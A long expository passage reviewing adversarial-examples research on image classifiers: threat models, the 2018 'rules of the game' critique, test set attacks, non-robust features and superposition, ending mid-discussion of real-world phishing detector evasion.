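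The most serious problem with the argument is that it applies to so many tests that it doesn't establish which one deserves thousands of papers. Accuracy on unmodified inputs is also a necessary condition, since making no change is harmless, and many defences reduce that accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic to recommend that researchers start with random content-preserving changes instead, because a model that fails under these will also fail against an expert who chooses among them.

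The argument is also of little use for measuring progress, because it works well for rejecting a defence but badly for ranking the ones that do better. The March 2021 model described earlier has an upper bound on robust accuracy against all harmless changes about 21 points above Mądry and colleagues' figure, but its actual accuracy against those changes might be no higher.

If a defence costs clean accuracy, somebody also has to decide whether it is worth the price. Goodfellow's answer, in both the keynote and the critique, is to estimate how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, overall accuracy is:

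(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

For one pair of models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defended model made fewer errors than the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the threshold is about 15%, assuming that an ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image. Stronger attacks on the defended model would raise both thresholds. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious and assumes that the attacker stays inside the ball, so applying it still requires the realistic threat model that researchers could postpone while they worked on the toy problem.

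### Reasons to test against an adversary

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for this research, and defending against real attackers is only one of them. They qualify even that reason, noting that although papers often mention altered road signs that fool self-driving cars, attackers may have little financial motive to cause a crash.

Another reason to test against an adversary is to find out how badly a system can fail when nobody is attacking it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An adversary searches for the fault deliberately, so if a strong adversary can't make the system fail, chance probably won't either. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) repeats this reason, using the example of self-driving car designers who may care about the worst case even if they don't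 believe anyone would try to make the car crash.

For this purpose, passing the test is much more informative than failing it, because a model can fail under attack and still cope well with random noise, as the linear example showed. But passing covers only the changes inside the ball, and a one-pixel camera shift may already be outside it.

The remaining reason is to compare machines with people, and it applies even when nobody is attacking the model. Some models beat humans on ordinary images, but an adversary can often reduce them to random guessing, which suggests that they make decisions very differently from people. Carlini and colleagues add that people in a hurry also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

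Catherine Olsson wrote in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between the two, while people in the media and in policy often miss it. A problem can be worth solving because nobody knows how to solve it, whether or not any attacker would exploit it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini makes a similar point about the well-known trick of making a classifier see a cat as guacamole. He says this is "not a real threat", but it shows how easily machine-learning models can go wrong in settings that do matter.

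The distinction is useful, but some researchers missed it as well as outsiders. Gilmer and colleagues quote defence papers that describe small changes as a "major security concern in real-world applications" and a "great security danger". If the norm ball is an unsolved research problem, progress on it does not by itself show that any deployed system is safer.

### Claims that one attack can refute

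A precise threat model also lets researchers refute claims about a defence. Suppose a paper says that its network labels at least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every change of up to 8/255. Anyone with the network can refute this by finding permitted changes that make it mislabel more than 40% of the images. If the paper had instead claimed robustness to every harmless change, the network's designers could answer each attack by saying that the altered image no longer showed the same thing.

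Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the attackers had to study each defence separately. Each defence had made a specific claim that the attacks could show to be wrong, so readers learned more than they could have from vague claims.

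Gilmer and colleagues draw a gloomier lesson from the earlier rounds of broken defences. They find it "disquieting" that the field relies so heavily on one metric when later work so often overturns the reported values. A wrong figure stands until someone attacks the defence and corrects it. They would rather measure accuracy on kinds of alteration that the designers did not use in training, which they consider more reliable, though still limited.

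Other threat models can be just as falsifiable as the norm ball. "Every rotation of up to 30 degrees" is equally precise, and one misclassified rotation refutes a claim of perfect robustness to it. Carlini and colleagues make this argument for stating a threat model of any kind. In their checklist, they also ask anyone who justifies a defence on security grounds to model some adversary realistically, to justify any lp limit, and to try rotations and other changes if the defence is meant to be general. A paper that cites malware as its motive and then tests only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is precise enough to refute, but it doesn't meet the checklist's requirement for a realistic adversary.

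## The 2018 case that real attackers are not so constrained

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that papers on defending against small changes had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any particular security problem. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, including Goodfellow. His fast gradient paper had helped start this research, and he had co-written a new defence against small changes four months earlier.

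Gilmer and colleagues objected only to papers that promised better security but tested it just under the standard rules. They exempted older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, as well as studies of small changes that made no claim about security. They also didn't think only neural networks were vulnerable, since attackers can fool hand-written rules and camouflage can fool people.

### Five action spaces

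An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues sort action spaces by whether the attacker gets to choose a starting point and by what the finished input has to look like or do:

| Action space | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input handed to the attacker | A person can't tell it from the original | None found |
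| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input handed to the attacker | It clearly still shows the same thing | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It seems genuine to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries some kind of content or does some job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

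In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and a model is meant to recognise the copyrighted video and shut the stream down. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. In a nastier example, a harasser wants to post intimate pictures of a particular person on a social network that filters them. The harasser can make any change to the pictures, however visible, that leaves the victim recognisable.

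For non-suspicious inputs, one example is a voicemail or television advertisement that contains a command telling a voice assistant to unlock a door or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this example fits only if someone is in the room listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command out loud, because a spoken reply would reveal the attack even if the recording sounded innocent. Their other example involves a group of people banned from an area where cameras check every face. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and make sure everyone's face is visible. Anyone in the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real face.

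Spammers and malware authors can build their inputs from scratch, as long as the advertisement gets across or the program does its damage. The same category includes a troll trying to post something objectionable on a social network. The troll can use any offensive picture, unlike the harasser, who needs pictures of one person.

A thief with a stolen phone can show anything to its face recognition system. The thief still has to make a physical object, such as a mask, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate limit that could apply to any of their five categories.

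"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the perturbation would have to be indistinguishable, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who can then deny the attack or continue it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works will use a visible one or start from a different image.

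The claim that real attackers are not so constrained rests on a failure to find a realistic case where they are, so it is only as strong as the search. A single convincing example would refute it. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" called its scenarios sketches, acknowledged an incomplete understanding of the systems involved, and allowed that a realistic case might turn up later. It put the burden of finding one on whoever proposes a set of rules in the name of security, which seems fair.

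Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attacker who has to choose a method before the defender builds a model is at a serious disadvantage, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. Most defence papers seem to assume the order that is harder for the defender, who commits to a model that the attacker then studies. Papers on detecting adversarial examples often left the order unclear. Carlini and Wagner later broke many of the detectors with attacks designed for them, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have made that work unnecessary.

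### The usual motivating stories

Papers on small perturbations sometimes mentioned real-world dangers. Gilmer and colleagues examined five of these scenarios, asking whether the standard threat model fitted them and whether someone with the attacker's goal would attack the machine learning system at all.

In the most common scenario, an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it, though the best-known demonstration used clearly visible stickers. An attacker who wants a crash could also put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, none of which takes any expertise. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, adds another easy method, dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign. Self-driving cars already have to cope with sign detector errors, because signs blow over in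 the wind and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A detector that resists tiny alterations but misses unaltered stop signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

They found at least two malware defence papers that let the attacker change only a limited number of the features a detector extracts from a program. They thought it implausible that malware authors would pick a malicious program at random and then make only small edits, as measured by those features. Some malware already encrypts its harmful part and varies the code that unlocks it. They concede that an imperfect detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

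The face recognition scenario comes from a study of patterned glasses like those described earlier. At a checkpoint that admits only listed people, an intruder would probably have to get past a human guard as well as the recognition system. Gilmer and colleagues think a good prosthetic disguise would be a better choice than the glasses because it could fool both. Goodfellow returned to the glasses in his 2019 agenda, where he imagined a guard who only takes photographs.

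In the licence plate story, the attacker has a real reason to keep the change subtle, since the police may pull the car over for something unrelated. But a person may review the camera's pictures, and a driver who gets someone else's ticket can challenge it in court, so a misread plate just leads to a human check. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs would also work on human reviewers, and a retractable cover or fake mud might too.

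In the cheque story, a forger alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. If a bank teller later compares the image with the transaction, the teller will see the mismatch and the bank will reverse the payment. An old-fashioned forgery, which shows the false amount to people as well as machines, may go undetected for longer.

The five arguments vary in strength. The malware case is very good because the attackers exist and their methods are known. The stop sign case is weaker than it looks, because people notice a sign lying on the ground and put it back up, whereas a subtle alteration might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues grant this advantage of subtlety elsewhere. All five arguments are judgements about what an attacker would prefer, and the paper reasons about the effort and expense of attacks without measuring them.

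### Why a norm is a poor measure of visibility

Even if an attacker did need an invisible change, a norm ball would still be a bad description of what they could do. The one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues use as an example is easy to work out for a single sharp edge.

Take a colour picture of the CIFAR-10 size, 32 by 32 pixels, with a black left half and a white right half. Now move the edge one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels goes from white to black, so 96 of the 3,072 numbers change, each by the full 1:

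l2 size = √96 ≈ 9.8

l-infinity size = 1

The change is about 20 times the usual limit of 0.5 in the l2 norm and about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. But a person who saw the two pictures one after the other would struggle to say what was different.

A change of the same l2 size can also be spread evenly over the picture, leaving the edge where it was. Each number then moves by √(96/3,072), or about 0.18, which is 45 of the 255 colour steps. Black becomes dark grey, white becomes pale grey, and the picture visibly loses contrast. The two changes are equal in the l2 norm, but in the l-infinity norm the shift is more than five times as large as the greying, even though the greying is easier to see.

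Raising ε doesn't fix this, because an l-infinity ball that includes the shifted edge needs ε = 1 and so contains every possible picture. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce photographs from an earlier study that are all equally far from an original under l2, although some look nearly identical to it and others look badly damaged. They add that visibility also depends on how long a person looks and whether that person has a reason to search for differences. These conditions don't affect a norm, which is computed from the pixels alone.

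None of this was new. In February 2018, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had written in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that earlier work already showed that images could look alike without being close under an lp norm.

The ball can also include too much. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own CIFAR-10 network at the usual ε of 8/255 and collected the 2,629 altered images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that test, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed their original subject. The study was small and the judges were not independent,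 but it suggests that the same ball can exclude a harmless one-pixel shift and include changes that turn one animal into another.

### The test set attack

Under the standard rules, the attacker is given a random image and may change it only by a limited amount. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker may not need to change it at all. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed misclassified some ordinary images, so every one was vulnerable to this attack.

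As noted earlier, an error rate of r on ordinary images means 1/r tries on average. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which was high for a robust CIFAR-10 model in 2024. That gives:

r = 1 − 0.9368 = 0.0632

expected tries = 1/0.0632 ≈ 16

The chance of at least one error in k tries is 1 − 0.9368ᵏ. It passes 50% at 11 tries and 95% at 46.

The same network's robust accuracy was at most 73.71%, so an expert who knows everything about it and can search the whole ball succeeds on about one image in four. Someone with no expertise or knowledge of the network succeeds on about one in 16 just by sending photographs. A defence can make this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images, as Mądry and colleagues' did. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences had this effect.

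The calculation assumes that any wrong label suits the attacker. If the attacker needs one particular wrong label, and the network spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong answers, the expected number of tries rises to about 142. The calculation also assumes that nobody stops the attacker after a few failures. A social network might ban a user the first time it catches a prohibited picture. An attacker who needs an average of 16 tries would then usually be banned before succeeding, unless they can test pictures on a copy of the model and upload only one that works.

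Gilmer and colleagues give the real-life example of the "Not Hotdog" app, which decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People on Twitter enjoyed fooling it, and the paper collects some of their successes, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people presumably knew nothing about the model. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that the app could be fooled, but not how often it was. Modern Descartes concludes from the paper that people should worry about an army of internet trolls trying silly things before they worry about a sophisticated adversary.

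A low error rate may not be enough either. In an earlier study of an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and several co-authors found that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one input in 100 million. They also proved a tight limit on l2 robustness at a given error rate for that dataset, so a model could become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors. The 2018 critique acknowledges that nobody had shown the same limit for real images.

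### Two attacks on the best MNIST defence

Research under the standard rules had come closest to success on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues' network still resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, despite many attempts to break it. Gilmer and colleagues treated this network as a filter facing the harasser. The attacker could alter a digit in any way, as long as a person could still clearly see the original digit.

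Their first attack changed only the background. They treated every pixel with a value above 0.7 as ink and protected it, along with all pixels within two horizontal or vertical steps of it. The attacker could set every other pixel to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

In the other attack, the attacker drew a line across the digit at a random angle and submitted the result, trying another line if the network still got the digit right. The attacker needed a median of 6 queries to succeed, and no access to the network's weights, design or training data. We would expect that median if each line had a roughly 11% to 13% chance of success, although the true chance surely varies from digit to digit. The network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right, so an attacker who submitted only those would need a median of 58 queries.

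The paper called the background result unsurprising. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only to small l-infinity changes, and the background changes were enormous. A norm ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, so raising ε would not bring this attack under the standard rules. Neither attack counted as breaking a defence under the convention that a defence is judged only within the limits its designers state.

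The experiments show that a network can be the best available inside the ball and still have no resistance to a crude attack outside it. They don't show that adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the attack, because Gilmer and colleagues didn't report how an undefended network did against the same lines and backgrounds. MNIST also makes this attack unusually easy, since its digits sit on plain black and a simple rule can separate ink from background. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a motivated attacker could mark out the background of a photograph by hand.

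### Goodfellow's dissent

The paper concludes from the test set attack that anything that raises the error rate on ordinary images should be assumed to make a system less secure, because a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space can only be easier to attack. One of the five authors disagreed, in a subsection of his own.

Goodfellow argues that how easily an attacker can find a mistake, reuse it and transfer it to other models matters much more than the volume of errors. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which, for a given ε, produces exactly one altered image from each original. Ten thousand test images therefore yield ten thousand points, which have zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. Yet most undefended networks misclassify a very high share of those points, and the attacker knows exactly where they are.

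He also doubted that researchers should rely so heavily on the usual test set, because its images come from the same source as the training images and a deployed system may see quite different ones. He thought researchers should try to approximate the conditions in which a model will be used. Tuning a model for only ordinary images or only altered ones assumes that an attacker is either never present or always present.

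The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different attackers. Error on ordinary images is the right measure against an attacker who can only send ordinary images, but a very poor one against an attacker who can compute gradients. CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training have better clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, yet a competent attacker can make them fail on almost any image. The rule that more test error always means less security is therefore too strong, and it fits poorly with the same paper's request that other researchers specify their attacker.

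### The 7.1% figure

Goodfellow illustrates how to make the trade with the 7.1% figure mentioned earlier. When more than that share of inputs is attacked, a defended model makes fewer errors than an undefended one. He credits the figure to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The defence in that paper, ALP, trains an ImageNet network on ordinary and altered images together and penalises differences between the network's raw scores for an image and for its altered copy. M-PGD, a simpler defence in the same comparison, uses the mixed training without the penalty.

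Plotted against the share of attacked inputs, each model's overall accuracy is a straight line from its clean accuracy to its accuracy under attack. The undefended network starts highest and ends lowest, ALP starts lowest and ends highest, and the two lines cross at 7.1%. M-PGD lies between them at both ends and is never the best choice anywhere along the way. The crossing point depends on two differences:

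threshold = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + accuracy under attack gained)

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and 0.7% for ordinary training, a gain of 27.2 points. If the plot uses the same numbers, a threshold of 7.1% corresponds to a loss of about 2 points on ordinary images.

Within the month, the figure failed to hold for the publicly released ALP network. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked that network within its designers' stated limit, ε = 16/255, and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. They ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. The undefended network's accuracy also fell to roughly 0%. The defence therefore gains nothing under attack and lowers clean accuracy, which raises the threshold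 to 100%. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published results came from other, unreleased models, so the attack doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%.

Goodfellow warned in his lecture notes of June 2018 that a smarter attack could lower either model's accuracy. He also pointed out that the calculation is biased against the defence because it treats attackers as equally common whichever model is in use, when a more vulnerable model may attract more of them. The method is still a sensible way to think about the trade-off, even though its best-known number was based on a defence that probably didn't work.

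Kannan and colleagues had also written that they chose norm limits because these made benchmarking easier, that realistic attackers would probably do something else, and that their defences were not yet enough to secure a real system. Goodfellow therefore co-wrote two papers within four months that agreed the standard rules were unrealistic, and one of them proposed a defence under those rules.

### Evidence, judgement and advice

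Little of the critique is experimental. Gilmer and colleagues ran the two MNIST attacks and surveyed the rules used in defence papers. Their argument that norms match human vision poorly rests on arithmetic and earlier studies of perception, and the evidence that defences were repeatedly broken comes from other people's work. The paper's main claims are judgements that no compelling case needs an invisible change, that attackers would choose easier methods, and that a higher error rate makes a system less secure. Most of these judgements are good, but none of the measurements involved an attacker with something to gain.

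The 2018 paper argues that researchers should pick one of two paths. One, for anyone who claims to improve security, is to start from a realistic attacker, ideally one who already exists. The paper's example to follow is a study of spammers who misspelled the words that filters looked for, which presented a filter that could cope with misspellings. The filter still made mistakes, and a determined spammer could presumably have beaten it, but it dealt with something that spammers were doing at the time.

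A paper that takes this approach should define an adversarial example by reference to at least one real system and explain where the attacker's starting point comes from. The troll can start from any illicit picture, so a test that starts from random pictures would not represent this attack. If the defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, the paper should explain why the application can tolerate the extra errors. Gilmer and colleagues also called for new proxy metrics to replace the norm ball.

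The 2018 paper didn't assume that the attacker always has full knowledge. A company that lets users report bad content can correct some of its classifier's mistakes later, so a weak classifier may be good enough. How much a defender can rely on secrecy or human help depends on the system, which was another reason to specify the system being defended.

Researchers could instead keep the norm ball and drop the security claim. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argued that an error found by solving an optimisation problem is still an error, and worth removing if possible. It suggested that defences against small changes might be better presented as contributions to machine learning, and that researchers who present them this way should explain what the errors reveal about the models.

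## The case for small perturbations as a study of what models learn

Ten months after Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting work on small changes as machine learning research, six researchers at MIT, including Mądry, published a paper of that kind, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). They asked why small changes fool networks, and their answer doesn't depend on whether anyone would attack a system this way.

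Some researchers argue that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small change can reverse them. When an attack succeeds, the network may be responding correctly to a useful pattern that the attacker has changed.

### Features that a small change can reverse

Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

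useful: the average of y · f(x) is above 0

robustly useful: the average of [ the minimum over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] is above 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but stops predicting it when an attacker applies to each image x the worst change in Δ(x), the set of permitted changes.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and picked a new label for each training image, such as "deer" for a cat. They then ran 100 steps of PGD to find a change to the image, with an l2 length of at most 0.5, that made the network classify the cat as a deer. The picture still looked like a cat, but it was labeled "deer" in the new training set. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

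When the new labels were chosen at random, the newly trained network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would get 10% right, and a network trained on the original images gets 95.3%.

With random labels, the attack may add a little of a deer's visible appearance to the cat picture, and the network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also built a version in which every image was given the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labeled "deer". A network that learned from this set what cats look like would classify test cats as deer and score close to zero. The fresh network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps to identify real deer.

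They also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from a different image chosen at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. A network trained normally on the adjusted images had 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under attack at the usual l2 limit of 0.5. On the original images, accuracy under attack was 0% with ordinary training and 70.9% with adversarial training. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, though less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

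It is unclear why people miss these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse, or that people can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

### Two objections

Eric Wallace showed that the small changes are not needed for this effect. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with their wrong labels, got 49.7% of test images right. The wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. If the first network labels a horse in a green field as a frog, the new network learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

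In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. He looked for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the correct label. Under an l2 limit of 2.5, his changes fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but fooled a new one only 1.7% of the time. Standard PGD changes carried over 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the experiment with shifted labels, training on standard PGD images gave 33.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, and training on his images gave 2.8%.

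The MIT researchers accepted much of this. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they say that they never meant to trace every adversarial example to a useful feature. They regard Wallace's result as another case of features transferring from one network to another, and point out that Nakkiran's images also carry the labels the original network gives them, yet transfer nothing useful. Their response seems right. The objections weaken the central finding but don't refute it. The changes that standard attacks find often contain real information about the classes, though other harmful changes contain none.

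### Robust networks as a starting point for other tasks

If adversarial training steers a network away from faint patterns, what it learns instead might be more useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* using transfer learning, in which a network trained on a large dataset is adapted to a smaller task. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 image classification tasks. In one setting they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, and in the other they retrained the whole network.

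| Task | Frozen: robust | Frozen: ordinary | Retrained: robust | Retrained: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |

With frozen networks, the robust ones did better on all 12 tasks, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. The average gain was about 5 points, but more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR tasks. Retraining the whole network shrank most of the gaps, and the ordinary networks then did very slightly better on two tasks.

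It was surprising that robust networks could transfer better than ordinary ones, because they are less accurate on ImageNet and earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. Training one network design against changes of up to ε = 3 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, yet after transfer to CIFAR-10 it scored 97.27%, compared with 96.08% for the ordinary version.

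Salman and colleagues chose the best ε for each task, using separate training runs so that luck wouldn't inflate the result. The best values were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly a tenth as large for the other tasks. They suspected that image resolution was the reason, and when they shrank the images in every dataset to the size of CIFAR-10's, the differences largely disappeared. Why robust networks transfer well remained an open problem. The results date from 2020 and come from one family of networks trained only on ImageNet, so they don't show whether adversarial training would help the much larger pre-trained models that came later.

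### Superposition

A more recent explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. Researchers in that field often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but if few features are active at once, it can store many more by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

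Overlap between feature directions causes interference. If features i and j have directions fᵢ and fⱼ, activating feature i by an amount a also makes feature j appear active by a × (fᵢ · fⱼ). These errors stay small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that makes them add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Each contributes only 0.005 to the target, but together they contribute 0.5. The fast gradient sign method defeats a linear model in much the same way.

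Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Rarer features produce more superposition, so they trained 30 networks with different levels of rarity and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as large as the average input, measured by l2 norm. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in the toy networks superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

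Nobody can yet adjust superposition in a full-sized network or measure it directly, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features, and its error should be larger when more features overlap. They trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained at several values of ε, and the errors were smaller on the more robust networks. PGD images also activated about 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last layer they examined.

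The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but the evidence from real networks is much weaker. Gorton and Lewis take lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition because they can't think of another cause, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the vulnerability is due to superposition.

### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead study the set of all possible images to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9, which they call the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random noise, adjust the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", clip each value to between 0 and 1, and stop when that probability reaches 0.9.

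They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, one measure is:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It is about 10 for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network with no robustness.

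A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to reach it. For a randomly placed set, each direction in which it does not extend adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random point. With 20 dimensions that comes to about 509, and with 3,060 it is only 2. (The full distance has another part, which depends on how far the set reaches in the directions it does have.)

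Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions, averaged over the classes. Most samples still looked like noise, but Salvatore and colleagues got a recognisable horse, dog and deer from one network with 71% robust accuracy. The sets for those three classes each had 140 dimensions or fewer.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured dimension partly reflects how far the search had to go, which is close to measuring robustness a second time. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny adjustment, and the samples remain about as varied as the noise. Photographs are also a poor stand-in for human perception, since people recognise cats in drawings and badly damaged pictures that CIFAR-10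 does not contain. Only the toy calculation shows that dimension causes vulnerability, since the evidence from real networks is just a correlation.

### Whether any of this needs a norm ball

Ilyas and colleagues' definitions work for any precisely stated set of changes, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees. Their mislabelled training set also requires changes that are small enough that people still see a cat, for example, but flexible enough to add a deer's faint patterns. A norm ball meets both conditions. A rotation has only one number to adjust, so it could hardly add such patterns.

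The choice of norm still matters because it determines which features count as non-robust. Neither of the usual l2 and l-infinity balls for CIFAR-10 contains the other, so a feature carried by a single pixel value can be non-robust under l2 but robust under l-infinity, while a faint pattern spread over all 3,072 values can be the reverse.

Some of the evidence does carry over. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels under the l-infinity limit of 8/255, and a new network trained on standard PGD images still classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Networks can also learn to classify images from their finest detail alone, which involves no attack or norm. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed that finding as further support for their thesis.

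Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained to ignore texture, so training on perturbations from an lp ball may work better than at least one alternative. Superposition and the perceptual manifold are both defined without a norm, but the experiments on them used l2 attacks or robust accuracy at 8/255. It is not known whether rotations or changes of colour would give the same results.

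### Giving up the security claim

Engstrom and colleagues agree that lp changes are "a very small subset" of the changes models should withstand, and say they are interested in whether models rely on the same features as people. That is a respectable reason to study the norm ball, but a researcher who gives this reason can't also claim that higher robust accuracy makes a spam filter or a car safer.

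Using small perturbations to study what models learn also changes which papers are worth writing. A defence that gains one point of robust accuracy adds little understanding unless someone then examines the network. The superposition study and the misalignment study both examined robust networks that other researchers had trained and released. The field produced thousands of papers, but a few dozen varied networks may be enough for this purpose.

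Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are still relevant to safety. They call them a warm-up for the harder problem of making AI systems follow human values, since both require good behaviour across an enormous number of possible inputs. Their experiments cover only image models, so the connection to human values remains an analogy.

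## Whether real attackers keep their changes small

Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic attacker who needed an invisible change, but they searched mainly by thinking through possible applications. Other researchers have since examined the logs of a deployed system, surveyed practitioners and tested a case in which a visible change could expose the attacker.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

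In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another well-known company to steal passwords. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that fixed lists of bad addresses can't keep up with these pages. Some companies therefore now use machine learning to check whether a page looks like a known brand's. The detector in the logs combined several image classifiers, for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. It sent pages that it couldn't classify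 confidently to human analysts.

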